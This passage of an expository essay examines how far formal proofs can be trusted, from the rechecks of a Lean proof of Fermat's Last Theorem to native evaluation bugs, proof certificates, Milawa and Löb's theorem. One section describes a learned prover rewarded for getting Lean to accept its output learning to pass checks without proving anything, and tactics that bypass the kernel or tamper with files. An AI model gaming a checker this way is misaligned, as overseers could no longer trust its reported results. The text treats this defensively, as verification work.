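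Checking every card in isolation also made the proof files longer. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the result. Claude reported that some 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files exactly duplicate statements in other files. About a fifth of the lines are verbatim copies of declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma occurs in more than 300 files. A supporting lemma inside one card is invisible to the others, so the agents proved it again or copied it. This amounts to pasting in proofs instead of citing them, but on a much smaller scale than in the doubling example. Another 31% of the bytes are generated preambles that switch off parts of the library's automation, so that each proof keeps the environment in which the platform first accepted it.

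Repetition makes the proof slow to check and hard to read. It has no effect on whether the theorem holds.

### From a mark on a platform to one proof

Twenty-five minutes after the last step, a Claude agent told the project's readers to describe the result as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This caution was right, because the platform had checked about 30,000 conditionals but nobody had yet confirmed that together they proved the result.

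The morning after the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. The plan for this recheck closely follows the conditions for combining pieces. It called for checking that each proof's type matched its card, that its only axioms were the standard three and its declared children, and that the citation graph had no cycles and ended in theorems without open children.

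A day later the team built the whole tree as a single Lean project. This build has no stubs because every citation refers to a theorem the kernel has already accepted, so the build tests all the conditions at once. Anthropic set it to fail unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms, with no "sorry" anywhere. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

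The team then checked the proof with two outside tools. Comparator, a program from Lean's developers for judging proofs of uncertain origin, confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in a reference file and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. The second checker, nanoda, also accepted every declaration. The team ran nanoda with small published patches for speed, which Anthropic says do not change its typing rules.

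Buzzard, who had no part in the run, compiled the code on a machine that Anthropic gave him access to and ran comparator himself. He writes in his Xena post that it checks out. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also looked for cheating by asking an AI agent to pick out every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it returned, found that they defined a convenience tactic, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. Such a search is weaker evidence than a kernel replay, but it addresses a different worry, that the code might exploit a fault in the kernel itself.

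### Odd definitions in the middle

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains many definitions that no mathematician wrote, and some differ from those in the literature. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected parts of the code with the published papers and a second agent challenge its findings. The 1995 exposition defines a modular elliptic curve by several equivalent geometric properties. The definition in the Lean code instead requires a modular form whose coefficients agree, at all but finitely many primes, with certain numbers computed from the curve. The audit found no theorem in the code that connects the two definitions.

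At first sight this is alarming. If "modular" means something odd in the code, perhaps the proof shows less than it should.

It doesn't, because the word occurs only in the middle of the argument. Write M for "the Frey curve is modular", whatever the code means by it. The proof has two halves:

1. If there is a counterexample to Fermat's claim, then M.
2. If there is a counterexample and M holds, then there is a contradiction.

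Together the two halves rule out a counterexample, and M does not appear in the conclusion, just as the lemma does not appear in the conclusion of the cut rule. Suppose the agents had made the definition so weak that every curve counted as modular. The first half would then be trivial, but proving the second would mean proving all of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the definition were so strong that no curve was modular, the second half would be trivial and the first would be the whole theorem. A bad choice of M can make the proof harder to find or impossible, but it can't make a false theorem provable. This is an instance of conservativity, since the definition of M belongs to the new vocabulary and the conclusion is stated in the old one.

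The argument fails if the final statement uses an odd definition. Someone who redefined exponentiation could prove an easy theorem that looks exactly like Fermat's. So the single-project build also derives mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. People had added that statement to mathlib before the run, and it refers only to mathlib's natural numbers, addition and powers. The reference file that comparator used imports only mathlib, so no definition from the project could affect how Lean interprets it. A sceptic therefore needs to understand only a few lines of mathlib and can skip all the definitions in the 13 million lines.

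The protection covers only the final theorem. A mathematician who wants to cite Ribet's theorem or Mazur's theorem from this repository does have to read the definitions, and will find restricted versions that suffice for Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the project's documentation, none of these versions should be cited as a formalization of the general classical theorem.

### Has anyone replayed the proof on a later kernel?

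A kernel check is only as reliable as the kernel, and Lean's developers repaired a soundness bug in the kernel less than two weeks before the run began. According to their account, which skybrian quotes on a discussion forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug was reported and repaired in the week of 27 July.

Anthropic reports moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of mathlib. The move changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. But the company doesn't state which version each of its checks used, or whether the kernels included the July repair, so the public record doesn't show whether a repaired official kernel has accepted the whole proof. Nanoda's acceptance partly makes up for this, because a separately written kernel may not share a bug in the official kernel's code.

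The string fault that Trail of Bits found is less worrying, although it affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1. A proof can exploit it only by relying on compiled code, which adds an axiom to the report. The single-project build would have failed.

The move to Lean 4.33 also shows that rechecking an old proof by rebuilding it from source takes a lot of work. New versions of Lean and mathlib change how tactics behave, so about a quarter of the files had to be edited before any kernel could check them again. Exporting the finished proof terms avoids this problem, because a repaired checker can check the export without running any tactics.

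## What do tactics and heavy computation do to a conclusion?

A checker can verify exported proof terms without running any tactics, so an ordinary tactic can have bugs, or be a neural network, without putting a theorem at risk. Long calculations are harder to handle because a proof that spells out every arithmetic step may be too large for any kernel to check. Proof assistants offer several ways around this, some of which add software to the trusted base.

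### From a goal to a proof term

Mathlib's tactic `linarith` proves linear inequalities, such as this one about rational numbers:

```
theorem bound (x y : ℚ) (h₁ : 2*x + y ≤ 7) (h₂ : x + 3*y ≤ 11) : x + y ≤ 5 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic assumes the opposite of the goal, 5 < x + y, and looks for multiples of the three inequalities that add up to something absurd. The search uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear optimisation, which here can find the multipliers 2, 1 and 5. The tactic then builds a proof from library lemmas about scaling and adding inequalities:

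```
2 · h₁             4x + 2y        ≤  14
1 · h₂             x + 3y         ≤  11
5 · (5 < x + y)    25             <  5x + 5y
sum                5x + 5y + 25   <  25 + 5x + 5y
cancel             0              <  0
```

No number is less than itself, so the assumption was wrong and x + y ≤ 5. The proof term cites lemmas for these steps.

Suppose a bug made the search return 2, 1 and 4. The sum would then be 5x + 5y + 20 < 25 + 4x + 4y, where the two sides don't cancel, so the tactic would report failure. If the cancelling code also had a bug and reported success, the kernel would reject the term because the type of one step wouldn't fit.

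The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), describe a bug in which the automated tactics `lia` and `grind` produced proofs that the kernel rejected for certain integer expressions. Users lost proofs that should have worked, but they didn't get a false theorem.

### A certificate that 257 is prime

A calculation can show that 257 is prime, and Lean users can include that calculation in a proof in three ways.

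One way uses a certificate, a piece of data that makes an answer easy to check however hard it was to find. By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, a number p is prime if some number a passes two tests. The power aᵖ⁻¹ must leave remainder 1 on division by p, and for every prime q that divides p − 1, the power a⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾ᐟ𐞥 must not. For p = 257 we have p − 1 = 256 = 2⁸, so the only q is 2. The certificate consists of a = 3 and this factorisation. Checking it takes eight squarings, keeping only the remainder each time:

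```
3^2                                     remainder 9
3^4      9²   = 81                      remainder 81
3^8      81²  = 6,561  = 25·257 + 136   remainder 136
3^16     136² = 18,496 = 71·257 + 249   remainder 249
3^32     249² = 62,001 = 241·257 + 64   remainder 64
3^64     64²  = 4,096  = 15·257 + 241   remainder 241
3^128    241² = 58,081 = 225·257 + 256  remainder 256, not 1
3^256    256² = 65,536 = 255·257 + 1    remainder 1
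```

The last two lines show that the powers of 3 first return to remainder 1 at 3²⁵⁶, so they pass through 256 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 256. No power of 3 shares a factor with 257, because each power has a multiple that leaves remainder 1. So none of the numbers from 1 to 256 shares a factor with 257, which means 257 is prime.

A program looking for a certificate might propose a = 2 by mistake. The power 2¹⁶ already leaves remainder 1, so 2¹²⁸ does too, and the check fails.

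Mathlib contains Lucas's theorem, and a tactic can write out each squaring as a small proved equation. The kernel then checks everything, so the trusted base stays the same. Trial division of a 40-digit prime takes up to 10²⁰ divisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion per second, whereas each power in the certificate takes about 130 squarings. The drawback, which Mitra (2025) complained about in *Proofs by computation*, is that programs that build such proofs take a lot of work for each specific problem.

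### Trial division inside the kernel

The kernel can also do the whole calculation itself:

```
def noDivisor (n : Nat) : Bool :=
  (List.range n).all fun d => d ≤ 1 || n % d != 0

theorem noDivisor_sound (n : Nat) (hn : 2 ≤ n)
    (h : noDivisor n = true) : Nat.Prime n :=
  ...                            -- an ordinary proof, written once

theorem prime_257 : Nat.Prime 257 :=
  noDivisor_sound 257 (by decide) (by decide +kernel)
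```

The function `noDivisor` divides n by every number from 2 to n − 1 and returns true if every division leaves a remainder. The theorem after it states that n is prime whenever the function returns true. To accept `prime_257`, the kernel must confirm that `noDivisor 257` equals `true`. It does this by running the function, which performs 255 divisions that the proof term doesn't record.

This method is called computational reflection. The author proves one soundness theorem about a program instead of a theorem about each number. A bug in the program can't lead to a false conclusion. If `noDivisor` skipped 3, it would return true for 9, and nobody could prove the soundness theorem.

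Reflection adds no new component to the trusted base, because the kernel already evaluates functions when it compares types. But reflection relies more heavily on that part of the kernel, including its arithmetic. Lean normally uses an outside library, GMP, to handle very large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer since version 4.34, because bugs in earlier GMP versions can lead to unsound results in corner cases.

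Careful authors can carry out large computations inside Lean's kernel. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8, 9 and 36. Paul Erdős, Richard Mollin and Gary Walsh conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) confirms this for numbers below 10^14 by splitting the work into 3,204 evaluations, all run in the kernel.

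Other calculations are too slow to run routinely in the kernel. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) lets users run the same finite checks in either the kernel or compiled code. The largest files can need hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory in the kernel, so compiled code is the practical choice for daily work.

### Believing compiled code

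If the author of `prime_257` writes `native_decide` in place of `decide +kernel`, Lean translates `noDivisor` into machine code and runs it outside the kernel. When the code returns true, Lean adds an axiom:

```
noDivisor 257 = true
```

The kernel doesn't repeat the divisions. It checks only that the primality of 257 follows from this axiom and the soundness theorem.

The new axiom is true, but the evidence for it is a program's output. The trusted base now includes Lean's compiler, its runtime system, the C compiler and the arithmetic library. It also includes all code that the compiler substitutes for a definition.

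Such substitutions are common because programs that follow the logical definitions directly are slow. In the logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so a million is zero with the successor function applied a million times, but a running program stores it in binary. Lean's manual defines a string as a sequence of Unicode characters, but at run time a string is an array of bytes. Library authors can annotate a definition to make the compiler use other code, and two of these annotations, `implemented_by` and `extern`, don't require a proof that the two versions agree.

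Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that users of native evaluation trust the compiler and also "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", because anyone who writes a library can add more.

### When code and definition disagree

In December 2025 cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, posted this expression:

```
#[1, 2, 3].foldl (. + .) 0 (stop := 5)
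```

It adds up the elements of a three-element array, starting from a total of 0 and stopping at position 5. The logical definition stops at the end of the array and gives 6, but the substituted code returned the starting total, 0. Evaluating by the definition proved that the result was 6 and `native_decide` proved that it was 0, so Lean accepted a proof of False.

The string bug that Trail of Bits used in its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem is the same kind of mismatch. The firm found the bug while testing GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on code review.

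Lean's kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom `native_decide` had added. The axiom report listed that axiom as `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`.

The string function also had a memory fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for that fault about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch between the function and its definition five days after the report. Lean 4.34.0 contains both fixes.

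*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a formal analysis of a trading card game, proves 145 of its 2,627 theorems with `native_decide`, including all its results about equilibria. It warns that a single bug in Lean's code generator could invalidate all 145, but adds that nobody has reported such a bug in practice. That may be true of the particular bug it describes, but cmlsharp had posted a closely related one seven months earlier.

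The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats tactics that use native evaluation for one specific purpose, such as `bv_decide`, as less risky because they run fixed code that Lean's developers have vetted. A direct call to `native_decide` can run any function from any library, so trusting its result requires trusting every substitution in those libraries.

### One axiom for each computation

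Until Lean 4.28, all proofs by native evaluation used the same general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. When the kernel checked a proof that used this axiom, it ran the compiled code to get the answer. The axiom report listed the axiom together with `Lean.trustCompiler`, and the report was the same whether a theorem depended on one computation or a thousand.

Breitner (2026) announced a different design in *Heads up*, released with Lean 4.29 in March 2026. The tactic now runs the computation first and records the result as a separate axiom, so the kernel no longer has to call compiled code for these proofs. A reader can see from the report how many computations a theorem depends on, and can click an axiom's name in the editor to find the tactic that added it.

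External checkers have no access to Lean's compiler. They can check that a theorem follows from the recorded axioms, but not whether the axioms are true.

The new reports can be long. The one for *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) lists 1,215 native axioms in addition to the standard three. Nobody would inspect each one carefully, but a script can confirm that each states that a particular checker returned true on particular data. If an ordinary Lean proof shows that the checker is sound, the only remaining doubt is whether the compiled code ran it correctly.

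Searching the source for `native_decide` does not replace reading the report, because a proof can rely on Lean's compiler and interpreter without using that tactic. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) does this for 25 checkers.

Mathlib doesn't accept proofs by native evaluation. Axiom Math's online proof-checking service rejects the axioms that `bv_decide` adds, unless the user explicitly allows them.

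### Certificates need sound checkers

The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about machine integers, combines all three methods. It turns the goal into a puzzle for a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a list of clauses. If no assignment exists, the solver returns a refutation. Here is a small one, with four clauses and two derived lines:

```
1.  a or b
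2.  not a, or b
3.  a, or not b
4.  not a, or not b
5.  b                  from 1 and 2
6.  contradiction      from 5, 3 and 4
```

To check line 5, the checker assumes b is false. Clause 1 then makes a true, which violates clause 2, so b must be true. To check line 6, it starts from b. Clause 3 then makes a true, which violates clause 4. The checker never has to search, because each derived line lists the lines it depends on.

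Lean's standard library includes a checker for such refutations and a proof that it is sound, so users don't have to trust the solver. But `bv_decide` runs the checker as compiled code, so the theorems it proves still depend on a native axiom.

A certificate is of little use if the checker is wrong. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, studied certificates for model counting, in which a program counts the assignments that satisfy a list of clauses. An existing checker written in C reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, and changing one line fixed the problem. A second checker came with a correctness proof in Lean, but the proof relied on two unproved library lemmas. Fichte and Szeider removed that dependency.

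Their own tool turns a count into a Lean theorem. The largest example concerns Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols occurs once in every row and every column. There are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. The proof uses 737 certificates totaling 7.9 terabytes, far too much for the kernel to check. Compiled checkers with soundness proofs processed them in about 90 hours.

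### The same theorem checked both ways

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) provides an unusually direct comparison between a formal proof that uses compiled checks and one that uses only the kernel. The theorem concerns how many multiplications it takes to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices. The schoolbook method needs 27, and Julian Laderman found a method that needs 23 in 1976. Tomar proved that 22 are not enough when the only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. AI tools did much of the mathematics and wrote both Lean formalizations.

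The argument lists every form, up to symmetry, that part of a 22-multiplication method could take, and rules each one out. Search programs that need not be trusted produce the certificates, and Lean checkers that have been proved sound verify them.

| | Compiled checks | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms beyond the standard three | 4,381,047 | none |
| Computing time, in processor-hours | about 478,000 | about 530,000 |
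| Software that must be correct | kernel, Lean compiler and runtime, C compiler, arithmetic library | kernel and the software under it |

Although the two proofs have similar running times, compiled checks run between a hundred and a thousand times faster than the same checks in the kernel, according to Tomar. The largest enumeration in the compiled proof has about 740 billion nodes, too many for the kernel, so the kernel-only proof replaces it with a short lemma and enumerations that are a tenth of the size in total. Someone who wants to avoid trusting a compiler may therefore need a better mathematical argument as well as more computing power.

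While preparing the compiled proof, Tomar also found that Lean looks up a compiled checker by name and doesn't confirm that the compiled file matches the current definition. In a test with a toy checker, a file left over from an earlier version led Lean to accept a proof of False. To guard against this, each batch of certificates records a cryptographic fingerprint of the compiled files it used, and a script accepts only batches whose fingerprints match the final build.

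The kernel checked all 14.2 million modules of the kernel-only proof, but Tomar then deleted the certificates inside them, so anyone who wants to replay the whole proof has to regenerate them first. In a random sample of 9,165 parts, 5,912 could be replayed without failure. The other 3,253 could not be replayed because they import a part that no longer exists. The axiom report has only three entries, but confirming the result independently would take a computing project similar in size to the original.

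### Tactics are programs that run on the reader's machine

The argument that tactics need no trust depends on a tactic affecting the outcome only through the proof it returns. A tactic with an accidental bug normally meets this condition. But a Lean tactic is a program that runs while the project builds, and it can do anything the user's account can do.

The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. A malicious tactic could add a theorem without sending it through the kernel, change how Lean interprets a statement, or tamper with other files. These are larger versions of the toy kernel's loopholes. The kernel's rules would still be sound, but the theorem on the screen might never have been checked against them.

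The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This doesn't assume anything about what an AI system intends. If training rewards a learned prover whenever Lean accepts its output, the prover may learn any method that gets output accepted, including one that proves nothing.

The tool `lean4checker` replays the stored declarations through the kernel in a fresh process, which catches simple attempts to bypass the kernel. But hostile code may have written the files that `lean4checker` reads, and may already have altered the computer it runs on. Protecting against a determined attacker requires running the build in a sandbox, an isolated environment that releases only the exported proof for checking elsewhere.

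## When may new inference rules be added, and can a system vouch for itself?

Tactics, reflective proofs and native evaluation all leave the primitive rules unchanged. A developer who finds proofs too long could instead change the checker to accept a new kind of step. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, warns that adding one more "obviously sound" extension is always tempting, and that such extensions are often unsound in practice.

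The induction that makes theorems trustworthy covers only rules shown to be safe. A new rule therefore needs its own safety argument, and some of these arguments stop working when the system grows.

### Two ways for a rule to be redundant

Consider a system with one axiom and one rule, which says which expressions are numbers:

```
                     n is a number
0 is a number       ------------------
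                     s(n) is a number
```

A rule is derivable if a fixed sequence of primitive steps leads from its premises to its conclusion. For example, "if n is a number, so is s(s(n))" is derivable because applying the primitive rule "if n is a number, so is s(n)" twice gives the conclusion for any n.

The reverse rule, "if s(n) is a number, so is n", is not derivable. The primitive rule only adds an s, so no sequence of steps leads from the premise to the conclusion for an unspecified n. But adding the reverse rule would not let the system prove anything new. Suppose the system has proved that s(n) is a number. The axiom mentions only 0, so the last step of that proof must have applied the primitive rule to "n is a number", which the system had therefore already proved. The reverse rule is admissible, like cut in Gentzen's calculus, because its conclusion is a theorem whenever its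 premises are.

Suppose we add the axiom "s(-1) is a number", where -1 is just another symbol. The reverse rule is then no longer admissible, because it gives "-1 is a number", which the system cannot prove without it. The argument that it was admissible depended on a list of every way a proof of "s(n) is a number" could end, and the new axiom adds another. The derivable rule still works and correctly gives "s(s(s(-1))) is a number".

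A derivable rule has a derivation that remains valid in every larger system. The proof that a rule is admissible may instead depend on considering all possible derivations. If someone adds an axiom or a rule, that proof no longer covers every derivation, and anyone who wants to keep using the rule has to prove it admissible again.

Admissible rules also apply only to theorems, so they don't necessarily establish the corresponding implications. For example, the reverse rule doesn't establish "if s(n) is a number, then n is a number", because someone who only supposes that s(n) is a number has no finished derivation to inspect.

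### Proving a procedure safe before running it

An ordinary tactic expands its result into primitive steps every time it runs. The logician Martin Davis and the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz considered this too restrictive, because it never lets a user add a really new rule. They described an alternative in a 1977 report, *Correct-Program Technology/Extensibility of Verifiers*, and a 1979 journal article. The user writes the new procedure as a program that works on formulas as data, and proves in the existing system that every formula the program accepts has an ordinary proof. After that, the checker may run the program and skip the ordinary proof.

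A small logic described by Harrison shows what such a program could save. Its only connective is ≡, "has the same truth value as", and its only rule concludes q from p ≡ q and p. In 1929 Stanisław Leśniewski showed that a formula of this logic is provable exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times. The formula

((p ≡ q) ≡ r) ≡ (r ≡ (q ≡ p))

passes, since each of its three letters occurs twice. A checker could count letters instead of working through a derivation. The derivations have no single fixed pattern, but every formula that passes has one, and it remains valid if somebody adds axioms. Accepting formulas by counting is therefore safe in larger systems too. Rejecting a formula as unprovable because a letter occurs an odd number of times is not.

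Robert Boyer and J Moore implemented the idea in a prover, NQTHM, and described it in *Metafunctions* (Boyer and Moore, 1979). A metafunction takes a formula as data and returns a simpler one. Their example cancels terms that occur on both sides of an equation, so that x + y + z = y + w becomes x + z = w. NQTHM used a metafunction only after the user had proved that its output was always a well-formed expression and had the same value as the input, whatever values the variables took. According to Harrison, either Boyer or Moore proved the cancellation metafunction correct in a day.

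NQTHM then ran the metafunction as compiled Lisp. The compiled code might not match the function in the proof, which is also a problem with `native_decide` in Lean today. For example, the Lisp of the time silently wrapped around when an integer became too large, so Boyer and Moore wrote their own addition function that stopped with an error instead.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Jared Davis took the method much further in his dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009). His system, Milawa, starts with a checker called Level 1 that accepts only primitive steps. Davis argues that this checker is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary review. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) report that the whole kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, with the Level 1 checker in the first 800.

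One of the kernel's four commands, `switch`, replaces the proof checker with another one that the user has written. The kernel agrees only if the user has already proved a statement called the fidelity claim:

```
for all x, axioms, theorems, arities:
  if    the new checker accepts x
  then  there is a p that Level 1 accepts
        and that has the same conclusion as x
```

"Arities" is a table of the known functions and how many inputs each takes. The claim holds for every list of axioms, theorems and functions, so it still applies after the user adds definitions. This deals with the weakness of admissible rules described above, at least as long as only these lists grow.

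The new checker at Level 2 can, for example, turn a proof of "A or B" into a proof of "B or A" in one step. Level 1 needs three lines:

```
1.  A or B          given
2.  not A, or A     primitive
3.  B or A          cut, lines 1 and 2
```

Milawa's cut rule concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that constructs these lines from any proof of "A or B". He then proved that Level 1 accepts whatever the function constructs and that the conclusion is correct. Functions for more complicated rules call the simpler ones, and their correctness proofs cite the earlier results without proving them again.

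Level 10 accepts conditional rewriting as a single step, and Level 11 accepts whole sequences of tactics. Davis could not justify the tactics all at once because the proofs became overwhelmingly large when written out for Level 1, so he proved each level's fidelity in steps that the level below accepts. According to the project's page, ACL2's *Milawa*, the finished prover found all these proofs itself and wrote each one out in a form the lower level could check. By 2011 the proofs covered about 13,000 theorems and took up 8 gigabytes.

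When Level 11 accepts a formula, nobody has to construct the primitive proof. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that Davis proved such a proof exists, leaving aside limits on time and memory. Skipping this step saves a great deal of work, but it leaves a sceptic with no primitive proof to run through a small checker of their own.

Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system written for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly. Jitawa contains 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Their final theorem is that for any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true statements.

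A program that always stops with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so it matters that Milawa ran through all eleven levels on Jitawa without an error. The theorem depends on HOL4, a mathematical model of part of the x86 processor, and 200 lines of unverified C that start the system. The work revealed two minor bugs in the kernel that careful readers had missed, but neither seemed to allow a false theorem.

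### Does anyone need this?

Harrison's survey quotes several researchers who called expansion into primitive steps hopelessly inefficient, but he doubted their claims because he found neither theory nor case studies behind them. He argued that search usually takes most of the time and doesn't have to use primitive steps. As a hard case, he implemented binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing true-or-false functions that is heavily used in hardware design. The version that produced primitive steps was about 40 times slower than a direct one. He considered this slowdown significant but thought it seldom decides whether a problem can be solved at all.

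Logic guarantees that some theorems have no proof of practical length. Take a sentence φ that says "every proof of φ has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If φ were false, it would have a proof, and a sound system would have proved something false. So φ is true. The system can prove φ by checking that no string of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it. But every proof of φ is far too long to write down. Harrison replied that nobody had shown that theorems of interest behave like this, and that a system with extra rules would have unmanageable theorems of its own.

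He objected on practical grounds that the fastest procedures use arrays and shared memory, which make programs hard to verify, and that extended checkers rarely produce a primitive proof for others to check. By 1995 only one major prover, NQTHM, had used the method, and its users seldom used it.

Harrison's doubts have held up well for ordinary mathematics. The 13 million lines of the Fermat proof needed no new primitive rules. Large finite searches are a stronger case against his argument because compiled checks are so much faster there, though Tomar found a kernel-only proof for matrix multiplication. Harrison also limited his conclusions to HOL, whose kernel had to carry out even the addition of two integers as a series of inferences. Lean's kernel can evaluate functions, which gives its users much of the benefit of new rules without adding any.

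### From "provable" to "true"

Milawa's `switch` command relies on an inference from "φ is provable" to φ, which the fidelity claim alone doesn't justify. When Level 2 accepts some data as a proof of φ, the fidelity claim shows that a Level 1 proof of φ exists, but the kernel then records φ itself as a theorem.

To study this step, logicians encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a theory of arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical statement "there is a number that encodes a proof of φ". The kernel's step is then a rule:

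```
⊢ □φ
------
⊢ φ
```

Harrison shows that this rule is admissible in any 1-consistent system. A system is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist. If such a system proves □φ, then there is a proof of φ, so φ was already a theorem.

Ordinary consistency isn't enough to make the rule safe. If we add the false axiom "S is inconsistent" to a consistent system S, the new system is also consistent, because S cannot refute the axiom, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the new system proves that a proof of a contradiction exists, and the rule would let it derive the contradiction itself.

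The corresponding implication,

□φ → φ,

is called the reflection principle: if φ is provable, then φ. It seems to be something that anyone who trusts a system should accept for every φ. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system can prove an instance of it only if it also proves φ.

### Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about □, which hold for any theory that can do a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

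```
D1.  If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
D2.  ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
D3.  ⊢ □φ → □□φ
```

D1 holds because the theory can verify any particular proof by calculation. D2 holds because joining two proofs with modus ponens gives another proof. D3 is the condition that the theory can prove D1 about itself.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Gödel's method of constructing such sentences gives, for any φ, a sentence L with

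⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L says "if I am provable, then φ". Now suppose that the theory proves □φ → φ. Then:

```
1.  L → (□L → φ)          from the choice of L
2.  □(L → (□L → φ))       D1 on line 1
3.  □L → □(□L → φ)        D2 on line 2
4.  □L → (□□L → □φ)       D2 on line 3
5.  □L → □□L              D3
6.  □L → □φ               lines 4 and 5
7.  □φ → φ                the assumption
8.  □L → φ                lines 6 and 7
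9.  L                     line 8 and the choice of L
10. □L                    D1 on line 9
11. φ                     lines 8 and 10
```

The theory therefore proves φ itself. Harrison compares the argument to the paradox of the sentence "if this statement is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. He says the theorem came first, and a referee of Löb's paper suggested the informal version.

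If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves the contradiction, which gives Gödel's second theorem. Therefore, no consistent system of this kind can prove □φ → φ for every φ. If Lean accepted a proof that its own logic is consistent, using only the three standard axioms, this would be evidence of an inconsistency in the logic or a fault in the kernel.

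The theorem also explains why the reflection rule has to remain a rule. If a system could derive φ from the hypothesis □φ, it could prove □φ → φ, so by the theorem it would already prove φ. Milawa may apply the rule to completed theorems because doing so doesn't require proving that implication.

Once the rule is part of the system, developers who want to reason about it there must distinguish what is provable with the rule from what is provable without it. Harrison shows that if a single notion of "provable" covered both, Löb's theorem could be used to prove everything. Nuprl's researchers therefore numbered each use of the rule and required any use nested inside it to have a lower number. In Milawa's simpler arrangement, every fidelity claim, up to Level 11, refers to proofs that Level 1 would accept.

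### What a system can still establish

A system can justify relying on any particular proof, because for each specific number p it can prove the statement "if p encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does encode a proof of φ, the system can expand that proof to obtain φ, and the implication follows. If p doesn't, the system can confirm this by calculation, and the implication follows because its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, however, the system can prove the general statement about all p at once only if φ is provable.

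A system can often prove the reflection principle for large parts of itself too. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, has infinitely many axioms. For any fixed N, ZF proves the reflection principle for proofs that use only its first N axioms. Every actual proof uses finitely many axioms, so one of these restricted principles covers it. But ZF cannot prove them all at once as a single statement about every N.

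A stronger theory can prove the unrestricted principle for a weaker one. For example, ZF proves that every theorem of elementary arithmetic is true. A reader who accepts ZF can then trust arithmetic, but needs separate reasons for accepting ZF.

Alan Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding to a system the statement that the system so far is consistent, even after infinitely many additions. In 1939 he showed that such extensions eventually prove every true statement of the form "every number has this checkable property", which includes Fermat's Last Theorem. This isn't a practical way to find proofs, because choosing the right extension already requires information equivalent to the answer.

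Relative consistency results are more useful in practice. Carneiro's 2019 thesis showed that Lean's type theory, as it then stood, is consistent if set theory plus certain axioms about inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets, is consistent. Set theorists have studied those axioms for decades, so the result reduces doubts about Lean's type theory to doubts about an older, better understood system.

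### How far verified checkers have come

In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to prove the soundness of a detailed model of its own kernel, though the model left out the mechanisms for introducing definitions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so Harrison gave two versions of the proof. The first uses ordinary HOL Light to prove the consistency of its logic with the axiom that an infinite set exists removed. The second uses HOL Light with an added axiom about a very large set to prove the consistency of the original, full logic.

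Harrison verified a model of the kernel rather than the OCaml program that runs. Candle, presented by Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues in 2022, closes most of this gap. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and its soundness theorem extends down to machine code. The proof, done in HOL4, assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists and that the model of the processor is accurate.

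In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast computation to Candle's kernel and extended the soundness proof to cover it. Some calculations became several orders of magnitude faster. Davis and Schwartz had this kind of extension in mind, except that here people made the change and a different proof assistant checked it.

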